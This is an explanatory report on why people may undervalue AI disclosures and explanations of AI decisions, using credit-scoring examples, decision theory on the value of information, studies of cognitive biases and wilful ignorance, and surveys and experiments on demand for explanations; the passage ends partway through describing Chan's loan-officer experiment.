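# Why the public undervalues AI disclosure and explanations, and what that means for policy

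## What is disclosed, to whom, and what "undervaluing" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) disclosure is information that an organisation gives people about the fact, extent or properties of its AI use, whether or not they asked for it. Examples include a notice that AI wrote a news article and a bank's account of why its scoring system rated a customer as risky. The European Union and the United States already require some disclosure by law. Yet many people decline explanations of AI decisions when offered them in experiments, which may mean that the public undervalues disclosure. Testing that interpretation requires knowing what information was offered, to whom, and what it was worth.

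### One refused loan

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes an example from consumer credit. An applicant in a set of German loan records from the 1970s wanted to repay over 48 months. The researchers' model, trained on such records, gave a 70% probability of a bad credit outcome, far above their 25% threshold for refusal. No bank ever used this model, but a bank that did could tell the applicant several quite different things.

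The bank could say that AI played a part. It could do this with an AI-use label, a short visible notice that AI wholly or partly made some content or runs a service. Here the label would be one line on the refusal letter. The bank could also say how accurate the system is, in this case that the model classified 76% of the test records correctly. It could explain why this person scored badly, or hand over the technical file, which documents what data went into the system, how it performed in tests and where it is weak. Engineers have standard formats for these documents, such as "model cards" for performance and "datasheets" for data.

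An explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the system itself works inside, whether from its design or through later analysis. A small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow its branches. The loan model is a random forest, which pools many such trees, and nobody can follow it that way, though the bank can still produce an explanation of a single score. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) distinguishes explanations from justifications, which argue that a decision was good and need not describe how it was made. A refusal letter can easily be a justification that looks like an explanation.

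Explanations come in three common forms. The most familiar ranks the factors that most affected the decision. SHAP, one such method, averages how much each fact about the applicant moves the score across all possible combinations of the other facts. For the German applicant, the length of the loan counted most heavily against approval, the low balance in the checking account came next, and the credit history helped. SHAP's raw output is a list of numbers such as +0.135, which means nothing to most borrowers.

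A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same. For the 48-month applicant, the lender would name a shorter repayment period, if that alone could have changed the decision. This form fits the way people ask questions. Miller's survey of the psychology finds that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected, and a refused applicant had presumably hoped for approval. A counterfactual also lets the lender keep the model's inner workings private. The smallest change is not always the most helpful one, because it may concern something the applicant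 cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals.

The remaining form is a written rationale. The bank gives the factor weights to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asks it to put them into prose. The applicant then reads that 48 months is "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, which is much easier to understand than +0.135. This step can also introduce new errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared the output of five language models with the underlying weights and found that the most frequent error was a "plausible falsehood", usually a fact in the applicant's favour that the text presented as a reason for refusal. Small models misrepresented more than half of the favourable facts in this way, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*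 (2026), a study of credit scoring, warns that such text can be more persuasive than the correct reason.

Even a true explanation may be of little use. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home already, either of which disqualifies it. A language model correctly tells the family that its assets are too high. The family reduces them, reapplies and is refused again because of the home. Arunkumar tested 20 language models on refusals under similar rules. Among explanations that fully stated at least one real reason in cases where several rules applied, 37% would have left the person still refused after fixing everything mentioned. Whether an explanation is true, whether people believe it and whether it helps them are therefore separate questions, and estimating its worth requires answering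 the last.

### Four audiences

The people who might receive all this want different things from it. A lay user has no training in AI and uses a system or sees its output, for instance by checking a credit estimate in a banking app. An affected person is subject to a decision. A professional, here the loan officer, decides with the AI's help. A regulator or auditor checks the lender from outside, usually afterwards. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives a similar list from legal requirements, but it has data scientists in place of lay users and includes consumer and workers' organisations among the affected.

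| | Notice that AI played a part | Accuracy figures | Explanation of one score | Technical file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user | Choose another service, or ask for a human | Decide how seriously to take the estimate | Learn what lenders look at | Very little |
| Affected person | Know that there is a score to dispute | Argue that errors are common, though not that this is one | Correct wrong data, appeal, apply differently | Little without a lawyer or campaign group |
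| Loan officer | Nothing new | Decide how much weight scores deserve in general | Notice when a score rests on something misleading | Learn which applicants the system handles badly |
| Regulator or auditor | Find out which lenders to inspect | Compare lenders, and groups of borrowers | Check whether stated reasons are the real ones | Test whether the system complies with the law |

The explanation column matters most to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues write that an affected person might use an explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or change something to succeed next time. Members of the public described similar uses. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), and others mentioned catching incorrect data behind a poor credit score. One participant added that a good explanation might show there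 was no point in appealing.

The loan officer reads the same explanation to check whether the score is right. For example, the system may have marked an applicant down for a gap in employment that the officer knows was spent studying. The auditor cares less about any single applicant and wants to know whether the lender's stated reasons are the real ones across thousands of files. An explanation written to satisfy the applicant may not show this, and an AI-use label only helps the auditor decide where to look.

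### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on disclosure measures trust, which differs from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour of acting on a system's output. The two often go together, but a loan officer may think the score is rubbish and follow it anyway because the bank insists. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses this as "reliance without trust". Overreliance means following an output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. An officer who accepts every score from a highly accurate system will do well on average but will still over-rely whenever the system errs.

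Trust can also be deserved or not. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something else was producing it, such as an attractive interface. By this demanding standard, even trust in a system that never fails is unwarranted if people trust it for its looks. Under a simpler definition, trust is unwarranted when it is higher than the system's performance justifies, which researchers can check without altering the system.

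On either definition, more trust is not always good. If the bank admits that its scoring system is often wrong and customers trust it less, they have understood the admission. So a fall in trust after disclosure is not evidence that people undervalue disclosure, at least until we know how much trust the system deserved.

### What it takes to show undervaluing

People undervalue information when they want it or use it less than it is worth. A researcher who claims this has to measure both how much people want the information and how much it is worth, and the first is easier to measure. Surveys record stated demand, which respondents can express without giving anything up. Other studies let people choose whether to look at the information, or measure their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to get it.

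Low demand for explanations is, by itself, weak evidence of how useful people find them. In *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), respondents strongly wanted to know why employers had turned them down, yet only 25% would pay more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal explanation. Their comments suggest that the price reflected fairness and what they could afford, as well as usefulness. Several thought employers owed them a reply for the effort of applying, and one pointed out that people without a job have no spare money for this. High demand can mislead too. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan of an experiment, separates practical value from curiosity and a sense of control as reasons to pay. Someone could pay a lot out of curiosity for an explanation that changes nothing.

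The most direct benchmark for the value of information is its worth to the person who gets it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure this by how much better people decide. They estimate the most anyone could gain by using the facts of each case perfectly, how much of that gain people miss on their own, and how much decisions improve when people receive the explanation. Measuring that improvement requires an experiment in which some people decide with the explanation and others without it. Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner, who already has the facts of the case and the AI's prediction and knows how such facts relate to outcomes, gains nothing from an explanation computed from those facts and that prediction. Explanations are therefore valuable to loan officers only so far as they fall short of ideal reasoning, as they surely do. The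 refused applicant, however, has never seen how the lender scores people and can learn something new.

A researcher can sometimes show that people undervalue an explanation without knowing what it is worth, by showing that they will pay less for it when it becomes more useful. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) showed people a loan that an AI had marked as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and asked what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because it could now reveal that the AI had misread the gap. Willingness to pay should therefore have risen, but it fell by 25.6%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

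A disclosure's worth to society can differ from its worth to the person who receives it. In Chan's main experiment, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. An officer who wants the bonus and a clear conscience may lose nothing by avoiding the explanation, but a borrower may lose a loan. The officers wanted the explanations too little given their worth to everyone, even if they made no mistake about their worth to themselves. Private and social worth can also differ when nobody has a bad motive. A refusal letter can be nearly worthless to someone who has already found another lender, but ten thousand such letters let an auditor see a pattern, and no single applicant has a reason to pay for that.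 Social worth is much harder to measure than worth to one person, partly because it also includes the harms of disclosure. Wachter and colleagues mention the loss of trade secrets and applicants who learn to game the system.

An easier benchmark to measure is how much experts value the information. Researchers can ask both engineers or lawyers and members of the public to rate a disclosure, then report the gap. But the gap measures only disagreement, and the experts may be wrong. Miller argues that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which data scientists came to trust models without good grounds, even though they understood some of the mathematics.

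Experts also have no agreed way of telling a good explanation from a bad one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour. One test keeps only the factors listed in the explanation and checks that the score stays about the same. Another deletes those factors and checks that the score drops. Both sound reasonable, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An auditor's verdict on the bank's letter may therefore depend on which test the auditor picks.

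A person can undervalue a disclosure or explanation by one benchmark but not the others. An applicant who never opens the technical file values it less than an engineer would, but the applicant could not have used it, and nobody else is harmed as long as an auditor reads it. An engineer might think the counterfactual explanation trivial because it reveals so little about the model, but an applicant who throws it away might have got the loan by asking for a shorter term.

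## Reasons to expect people to want too little explanation

Decision theory has a standard way to calculate what a piece of information is worth to the person who receives it. Take the payoff that person can expect when choosing after seeing the information, and subtract the payoff they can expect when choosing without it:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)\mid z]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a,s)]$$

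Here $a$ is the action, $s$ is a fact the person doesn't yet know (such as whether a borrower will repay), $u$ is the payoff, and $z$ is what the person learns. The formula averages over every possible $z$ because people have to decide whether to look before they know what they will find. Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, conclude from it that the value is never negative, since a person can always disregard what they learn, and that it is zero if the information could not change the choice. Ignoring such information can therefore be rational.

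Guo and colleagues suggest checking how much information about individual cases could improve decisions before testing explanations on people. In their medical example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Using everything in the patients' records perfectly, including X-rays, would raise the physician's expected score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best score from treating every patient alike. In a task where that gain was close to zero, explanations of individual cases could hardly help, and low demand for them would be sensible.

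### A flagged loan, worked through

Suppose an AI flags a borrower as high-risk, and there is a 50% chance that a gap in the borrower's employment caused the flag. If the lender approves the loan, it gains 100 if the borrower repays and loses 100 if not. If it refuses, it gets 0. The chance of repayment is 0.4 if the gap caused the flag and 0.2 otherwise. Approving is worth −20 on average if the gap was the cause (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100) and −60 if it wasn't. The loan officer refuses either way, so an explanation that reveals the cause is worth nothing.

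Then the officer finds a note in the file showing that the borrower spent the gap in training. The AI did not have this information, and it had learned from records in which a gap usually meant that someone had lost their job. If the gap caused the flag, the AI wrongly treated it as a sign of job loss, and the chance of repayment rises to 0.8. If something else caused the flag, the chance stays at 0.2.

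| | Approving, if the gap caused the flag | Approving, if something else did | Best average payoff without the explanation | Best average payoff with it | Worth of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | −20 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the note | +60 | −60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Without the explanation, approving now earns zero on average, the same as refusing. With it, the officer approves when the gap was the cause and refuses when it wasn't, which earns 60 half the time and 0 the other half. The officer should be willing to pay up to 30 for the explanation. If the training had raised the chance of repayment only to 0.5, the explanation would still have been worth nothing.

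The officer's best payoff stays at 0 with either the note or the explanation alone, but rises to 30 with both. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the extra value of one signal, for someone who will see another anyway, as the value of both minus the value of the other alone. By that measure, the explanation is worth 30 to an officer who will see the note. This is consistent with the proof by Guo and colleagues that explanations are worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has all the facts, because this officer doesn't know what else in the file might have triggered the AI's alarm, and the explanation supplies some of that information.

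The officer's decision now depends on whether the AI reacted to the gap, and the note doesn't include that information. To see this, the officer has to imagine two possible explanations and work out what to do after each. It is easy to conclude instead that the explanation has become worth less, because the officer was wondering about the gap and now knows about it.

People are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) discusses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet most participants in a 1998 experiment kept their original door. A 2021 market experiment is closer to the loan example. Traders made the right inference from a price they had seen, but not from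 a hypothetical one. An officer may likewise make good use of an explanation after receiving it, yet see no reason to ask for it beforehand.

Researchers can detect this reasoning error by helping people think through the decision without telling them anything new about the loan. Chan's participants offered less for the explanation after reading such a note, but offered 23.7% more when the experiment guided them through the logic. However, the guidance might also hint at the answer the researcher hopes for, so a stricter test would check that guided participants don't also raise their offers for useless explanations.

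The same weakness can make people want too much information. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), participants could buy clues in the form of card draws. Most bought at least one clue even when it should have left them only 55% sure of the answer, too little to justify its price. When a clue should have left them 73% sure, buying three was best, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity can explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but not why people bought too few of the stronger clues. If people treat explanations the same way, they will overvalue vague explanations and undervalue decisive ones.

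### Usefulness, feeling and understanding

The formula covers only one reason for wanting to know something. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) argue that people also consider how the information will make them feel and how it will affect their understanding of the world. Each consideration can lead people to seek information, avoid it or be indifferent to it.

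Cass Sunstein helped to write a US rule that made cinemas and restaurants display calorie counts. In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein recount that a friend responded to the news with "CASS RUINED POPCORN." They also describe how Sunstein's mother learned that her husband had a fatal brain tumour and kept it from him, because he could do nothing about it and knowing would have made him miserable. It would be odd to call her decision a miscalculation.

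Kelly and Sharot tested the idea on 543 people across five studies. In *Individual differences in information-seeking* (2021), participants rated how much they wanted each of 40 pieces of information about themselves, their health or finance. They also rated how useful it would be, how they would feel with and without it, and how often they thought about the subject, which was the measure of understanding. In the first study, all three ratings predicted what people wanted to know, and a model with all three fitted better than any model that left one out. Usefulness was the dominant motive for only 20% of that study's participants, against about 27% each for feeling and understanding, and the rest had no dominant motive. Making an explanation more useful may therefore do little to increase demand for it among people who mainly care how it will make them feel.

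*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies the framework to AI and lists biases that could distort each motive. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so its examples show what might happen but not how often.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, makes explanations seem less useful than they are. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine a user who thinks, "It usually gets things right, so why bother?" That reasoning can be sound if the system is accurate and its mistakes do little harm. To test whether people are misjudging an explanation's usefulness, researchers could ask them how often they think the system errs, tell them the true rate, and offer the explanation again. If demand rises only among those who had guessed too low, they had misjudged its usefulness. The illusion of control makes explanations seem more useful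 than they are. A user may repeatedly ask a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help prevent that outcome, when nothing the user does can change it.

Emotional biases can also lead people to want too little explanation. Unrealistic optimism makes them think that bad outcomes are unlikely, so they see no need to read about risks. Impact bias makes them overestimate how upset they will be and for how long. In Beretta and Rinzivillo's example, someone using an AI assistant for financial planning skips the part headed "limitations" because it would make them anxious. Whether this is a mistake depends on how accurately they predicted the anxiety. A researcher could test this by asking people how bad they expect to feel, showing them the text, and asking again an hour later. Anyone who feels much better than they predicted made an error.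 People who predicted correctly had real distress to weigh against the benefit of reading, and may have been right to skip that part, at least if nobody else depended on their savings.

Some people give up accuracy for comfort. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* (2023) gave participants clear figures for how accurate various sources were. Accuracy mattered most overall, but a large share preferred sources that leaned towards good news, and most of that group would choose such a source over a more accurate one. However, people don't always avoid bad news. Pierson and Goodman asked 300 people to imagine an hour in a locked room, after which they might gain or lose some money. Participants generally wanted to know the outcome at the start of the hour, even though they couldn't change it, and this preference was stronger when they might lose money. Pierson and Goodman attribute this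 to people using the hour to plan. A refused applicant may also want the reasons to help them plan, even while dreading them.

Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for whatever supports one's existing view, can affect understanding. An officer who already agrees with the AI may read the reasons in its favour closely and skip the caveats. Offering the supporting and opposing reasons separately, at the same price, would reveal this bias, provided both were equally likely to change the decision. The other bias that Beretta and Rinzivillo list for understanding, the belief that one already knows enough, has been studied in experiments for much longer.

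### Feeling that one already understands

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the accounts. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

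The effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation in the original data, and later studies have also found it for social mechanisms and the consequences of policies. Researchers still disagree about its cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possibility, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who has used an AI assistant daily for weeks could easily make that mistake and then decline an explanation as redundant.

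The illusion of understanding is stronger for human decisions than for AI ones, however. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, reports experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants considered a person or an algorithm that judged a defendant's risk of reoffending, read an MRI scan or picked a job candidate from a video interview. They thought they understood the person's process better than the algorithm's. Other participants, who first had to explain how the decision would be made, gave lower ratings of their understanding for both. The drop was larger for the person, and in some cases the difference disappeared. The researchers suggest that people project their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms. Consistent with this, participants who reflected on how they differed from a radiologist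 became less sure that they understood the radiologist, while the same exercise made no difference for an algorithm.

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge find a similar illusion about doctors' decisions and argue that it contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI. The illusion should therefore lead people to ask for too little explanation from doctors and judges, and relatively more from machines. By itself, it does not explain well why people skip explanations of AI decisions.

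In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that merely believing they could look up an explanation of an algorithm made people feel that they understood it, even if they never read the explanation. A link marked "Why was I refused?" might therefore make people less inclined to click on it. Reading an explanation can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study is small, but people who feel this confident after one explanation have little reason to ask for a second.

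False confidence in one's understanding of a system is an error on the person's part, and Rozenblit and Keil's procedure can reveal it. Researchers can ask people to write out how the system reaches its decisions, then offer them the explanation again. If they now want it, they had been relying on knowledge they didn't have. The error doesn't necessarily harm them, since people who can't explain how a zip works can still use one. It harms a refused applicant only if a better understanding would have changed what they did next.

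### The effort of reading

Someone may correctly see that an explanation is useful and still not read it. In *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), a person who has seen the first part of a message goes on to the second only if it is worth at least as much to them as the effort it takes. For the loan officer with the training note, the explanation is worth 30. If the loan were a hundredth of the size, the same explanation would be worth 0.30, and even a minute's reading might be too much. In Pierson and Goodman's locked room, interest in knowing also fell as the imagined fee rose from nothing to $2,000.

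People who skip an explanation because of the effort of reading it make an error only if they overestimate that effort. Researchers can check this by asking people how long they expect the reading to take and then timing them. They can also test a shorter version. If people ignore four pages but read one line that would lead to the same decision, they wanted the information and the length put them off. The remedy is then to write better explanations, since telling the public to value them more would achieve little.

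### When other people bear the cost or get the benefit

In all these cases, the person who skips the explanation is the one who might lose by it, but in other situations it is often someone else who loses. Wilful ignorance is the avoidance of easily available information about how one's choices affect others, typically as an excuse to be selfish. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* describes a simple game that psychologists and economists use to study it. One player chooses between $5 for each of two people and $6 for themselves with $1 for the other. In the version that tests for wilful ignorance, the player sees their own payoffs but has to ask to see the other person's. Looking is free, and the option that is better for the player may be better for both.

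*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it. The meta-analysis interprets the avoidance mainly as excuse-seeking, which lets people keep money for themselves and still think well of themselves.

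*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) points out a weakness in that interpretation. A player who hasn't looked knows only that one option pays them more, so has no reason to choose the other. Someone who was bored will therefore look just as selfish as someone looking for an excuse. The paper's experiment, with 878 people, separated the motives by changing whose money was at stake. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% stayed ignorant. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still did. Even when one option was better for a charity and no worse for anyone, 13.5% didn't click to find out which.

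Tho Pesch and colleagues compared each person's choices across the three situations and estimated that only about 21% of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake behaved like excuse-seekers. Another third seemed inattentive, and about a fifth seemed to dislike making trade-offs of any kind. The percentages are rough because they are inferred from patterns of choice and because people less inclined to be generous were more likely to drop out of the experiment. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that anyone who leaves an explanation unopened is looking for an excuse.

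A loan officer who avoids explanations to keep an excuse has judged their private value correctly, but that value differs from their social value. Teaching the officer about the value of information therefore won't help. An inattentive officer, by contrast, might regret missing the explanations. Changing the incentives distinguishes the two causes. An officer on a flat wage has no profit to protect, so excuse-seeking should fade while inattention continues. In Chan's experiment, the effect of the bonus nearly vanished once the explanations contained no demographic details, which points to excuse-seeking. Handing the decision to a committee may not stop excuse-seeking. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment on climate-related choices, found that people chose more selfishly when they didn't initially see the harm to others, both in votes and in individual decisions.

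Low demand for explanations can also leave others worse off when nobody has anything to hide. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* valued explanations as a way to expose discrimination in screening job applicants. A few worried that medical knowledge would advance more slowly if an AI diagnosed strokes without giving reasons. In both cases, most of the people who would benefit do not read the explanation themselves.

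People may want too little explanation because checking one can help others more than it helps them. Suppose that reading a refusal letter and checking it against one's records takes effort worth 5 and gives the applicant an expected benefit of 3. It then makes sense for the applicant to throw the letter away. Suppose also that each reader has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing a fault in the system, and that correcting it would benefit 1,000 later applicants by 10 each. One person's reading then has an expected benefit of 100 to others, while the reader loses 2. The fault needs finding only once, so each additional reader adds less benefit, and a few informed readers might protect everyone else. But each applicant has the same reason to leave the checking to others.

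Offering applicants a share of what they save others by finding faults would show whether demand for explanations is low because those savings go to other people. If applicants then start reading the letter, they already understood its value to themselves but had no reason to act on its value to others. If they still throw it away when the reward easily covers the effort, they are probably misjudging how much work it takes or how likely they are to find a fault.

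## What people say they want and what they choose

Large majorities tell pollsters that they want to know when AI is involved. In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, a poll of 1,509 American adults from summer 2025, 71% favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, 6% were opposed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Meltwater, which sells media-monitoring software, and the pollster YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 consumers in seven markets for a report published in 2026. According to *Australians demand AI labelling as trust concerns grow* (Lagonsin, 2026), 86% of the Australian respondents wanted brands to label AI-generated material. The Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) gives the same 86% as a global result, so one of the two articles may have attributed it wrongly.

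Headlines can also overstate what a survey found. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans how important it was to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Of those surveyed, 76% said it was extremely or very important, and 12% felt confident that they could tell. The trade site Search Engine Journal reported this in *Pew* as 76% wanting AI content labelled. But the question wasn't about labels, and some of those people might prefer better detection tools or less AI content.

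Someone who favours a labelling law is also expressing a political view. They may want labels to help their parents or to keep publishers honest, even if they never look at one themselves. If few people read the labels, that won't prove that the 71% were insincere.

### Explanations against accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked about explanations in much more detail in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Before the release of ChatGPT, they ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They told participants that an AI was "explainable" (in some studies, "understandable") if people could know, in non-technical terms, how it reached its decisions. In the first five studies, participants rated how important this was from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning "moderately important".

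| Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 Americans | 20 real uses of AI | Median rating of 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures |
| 258 Americans (representative sample) | A range of real uses of AI | Average of 3.70, with high-stakes uses 1.49 points above low-stakes ones |
| 246 Britons (representative sample) | A range of real uses of AI | Average of 3.68, with high-stakes uses 1.52 points above low-stakes ones |
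| 84 Americans | Five uses, each with high or low stakes and scarce or plentiful resources | High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity added 0.49 |
| 261 Americans (representative sample) | The same five uses, at accuracy levels from 60% to 90% | Slightly lower ratings for more accurate systems, but averages of at least 3.72 at every level |
| 112 Americans | Explainability against accuracy, on a single slider | A preference for accuracy, stronger when stakes were high or resources scarce |
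| 1,344 Americans (representative sample) | The same slider, but with only one combination of stakes and scarcity per person | A similar preference for accuracy, which stakes and scarcity barely changed |

Participants set the slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high, which is also when people had rated explanations as most important. These results are compatible because people can care more about both accuracy and explanations in such cases and still care most about accuracy. When an AI allocates scarce vaccines, for example, mistakes do more damage, so it matters more both to avoid them and to be able to find them.

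The preference for accuracy was also fairly mild. The reported test statistics imply that the average response was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. The slider itself favoured accuracy, because its other end was an AI that was "not at all accurate", and a clear explanation of a worthless answer is of little use. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive. The slider did not offer the kind of choice a hospital is more likely to face, such as one between an opaque system that is right 92% of the time and a system that gives reasons and is right 88% of the time.

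Two British citizens' juries came closer to it. Each brought together 18 members of the public for five days to hear from expert witnesses and vote on three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. According to HERC, a health research centre in Manchester, there were four scenarios. In the first two, an AI diagnosed strokes or found matches for kidney transplants. In the third, it decided which job applicants to interview, and in the fourth, which people in the criminal justice system to offer rehabilitation instead of the usual court procedure.

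The jurors put accuracy first in the medical scenarios. In the other two, they valued explainability as much as accuracy, or more. Those who favoured explanations argued that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that humans could find and correct biases in the system. This is close to what follows from the theory of information value, since a rejected job applicant may be able to act on the reasons, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the diagnosis to be right. The 36 jurors are too few to represent a country, but they had spent days on the question.

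People may also refuse to choose between accuracy and other things they value if they can have both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), only 3% of Americans would rely on AI alone to read medical scans if it had proved more accurate than humans, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. These respondents wanted something besides accuracy, although a human reader isn't the same as an explanation.

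Some professionals are also willing to give up explanations. In a survey of 300 bank executives sponsored by the software companies SAS and Microsoft, 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. But people who have to defend an AI's output to colleagues can prefer a model they can explain. In Hammann and Wouters (2025), *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, cost experts at a German carmaker mostly chose simpler, explainable models for estimating what a new product would cost, even though these were less accurate. Explanations mattered more to them early in a product's development and when there was a large gap to the target cost, presumably because others ask the most questions then.

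### Answers that cost nothing

Telling a pollster that explanations are important takes no effort. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes how this misleads software designers. When designers offer users a particular explanation, users tend to accept because there seems to be no downside. Researchers call this the "why-not mentality". Designers can instead ask users an open question about what they would like explained, but users then have to guess what they would want in a situation they aren't in. Real explanations take time to read and interrupt what the person is doing, which survey respondents don't have to consider.

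Deters and colleagues asked 66 people about programs they had just used and what they were doing when they needed something explained. The need often depended on the situation. For example, someone who mistypes a password wants an explanation only after failing several times. In an earlier experiment, Deters's group built a program that offered explanations at every point and recorded which ones people opened. This method measures demand better because users had to spend time opening the explanations, but it requires somebody to write them all first.

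Mentioning a price can change people's answers a great deal, as it did in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* The researchers emailed nearly 13,000 users of an Australian job site, and 141 completed the survey. There was no reward, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents had never received an explanation for a rejection, and they described feeling frustrated, "crushed" or "treated like number". When asked what an explanation should contain, some wrote only "the truth". But when asked what they would pay for one, 44% put zero and only a quarter went above 20 Australian dollars.

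Some respondents who would not pay 20 dollars for an explanation may still have valued it at that much or more. Just over 40% of respondents said they would not apply again to an employer that gave no explanation, which could be a far greater sacrifice for a job seeker than paying 20 dollars. Both answers are hypothetical, so neither is strong evidence of demand, but they are easy to reconcile if people objected to the idea of paying. The researchers suggest that charging for an explanation is a "repugnant transaction", meaning one that disgusts people regardless of the price.

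### Loan officers who could look

Chan's experiments observed people making choices with real consequences. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read about two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. The participant could follow the AI and approve one $10,000 loan, or override it and approve both. A private American lender would then act on randomly selected responses. The analysis excluded anyone who failed a question checking that they understood this.

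Chan planned to give half the participants a flat $0.50 bonus and the other half a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when given the option. Under the plan, only about a quarter of participants could choose whether to see the scores, so the two percentages partly describe different people.

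Chan found that participants with the repayment bonus were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations than those on flat pay. The gap was about 10 points in a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even, which left no evidence of discrimination to avoid.

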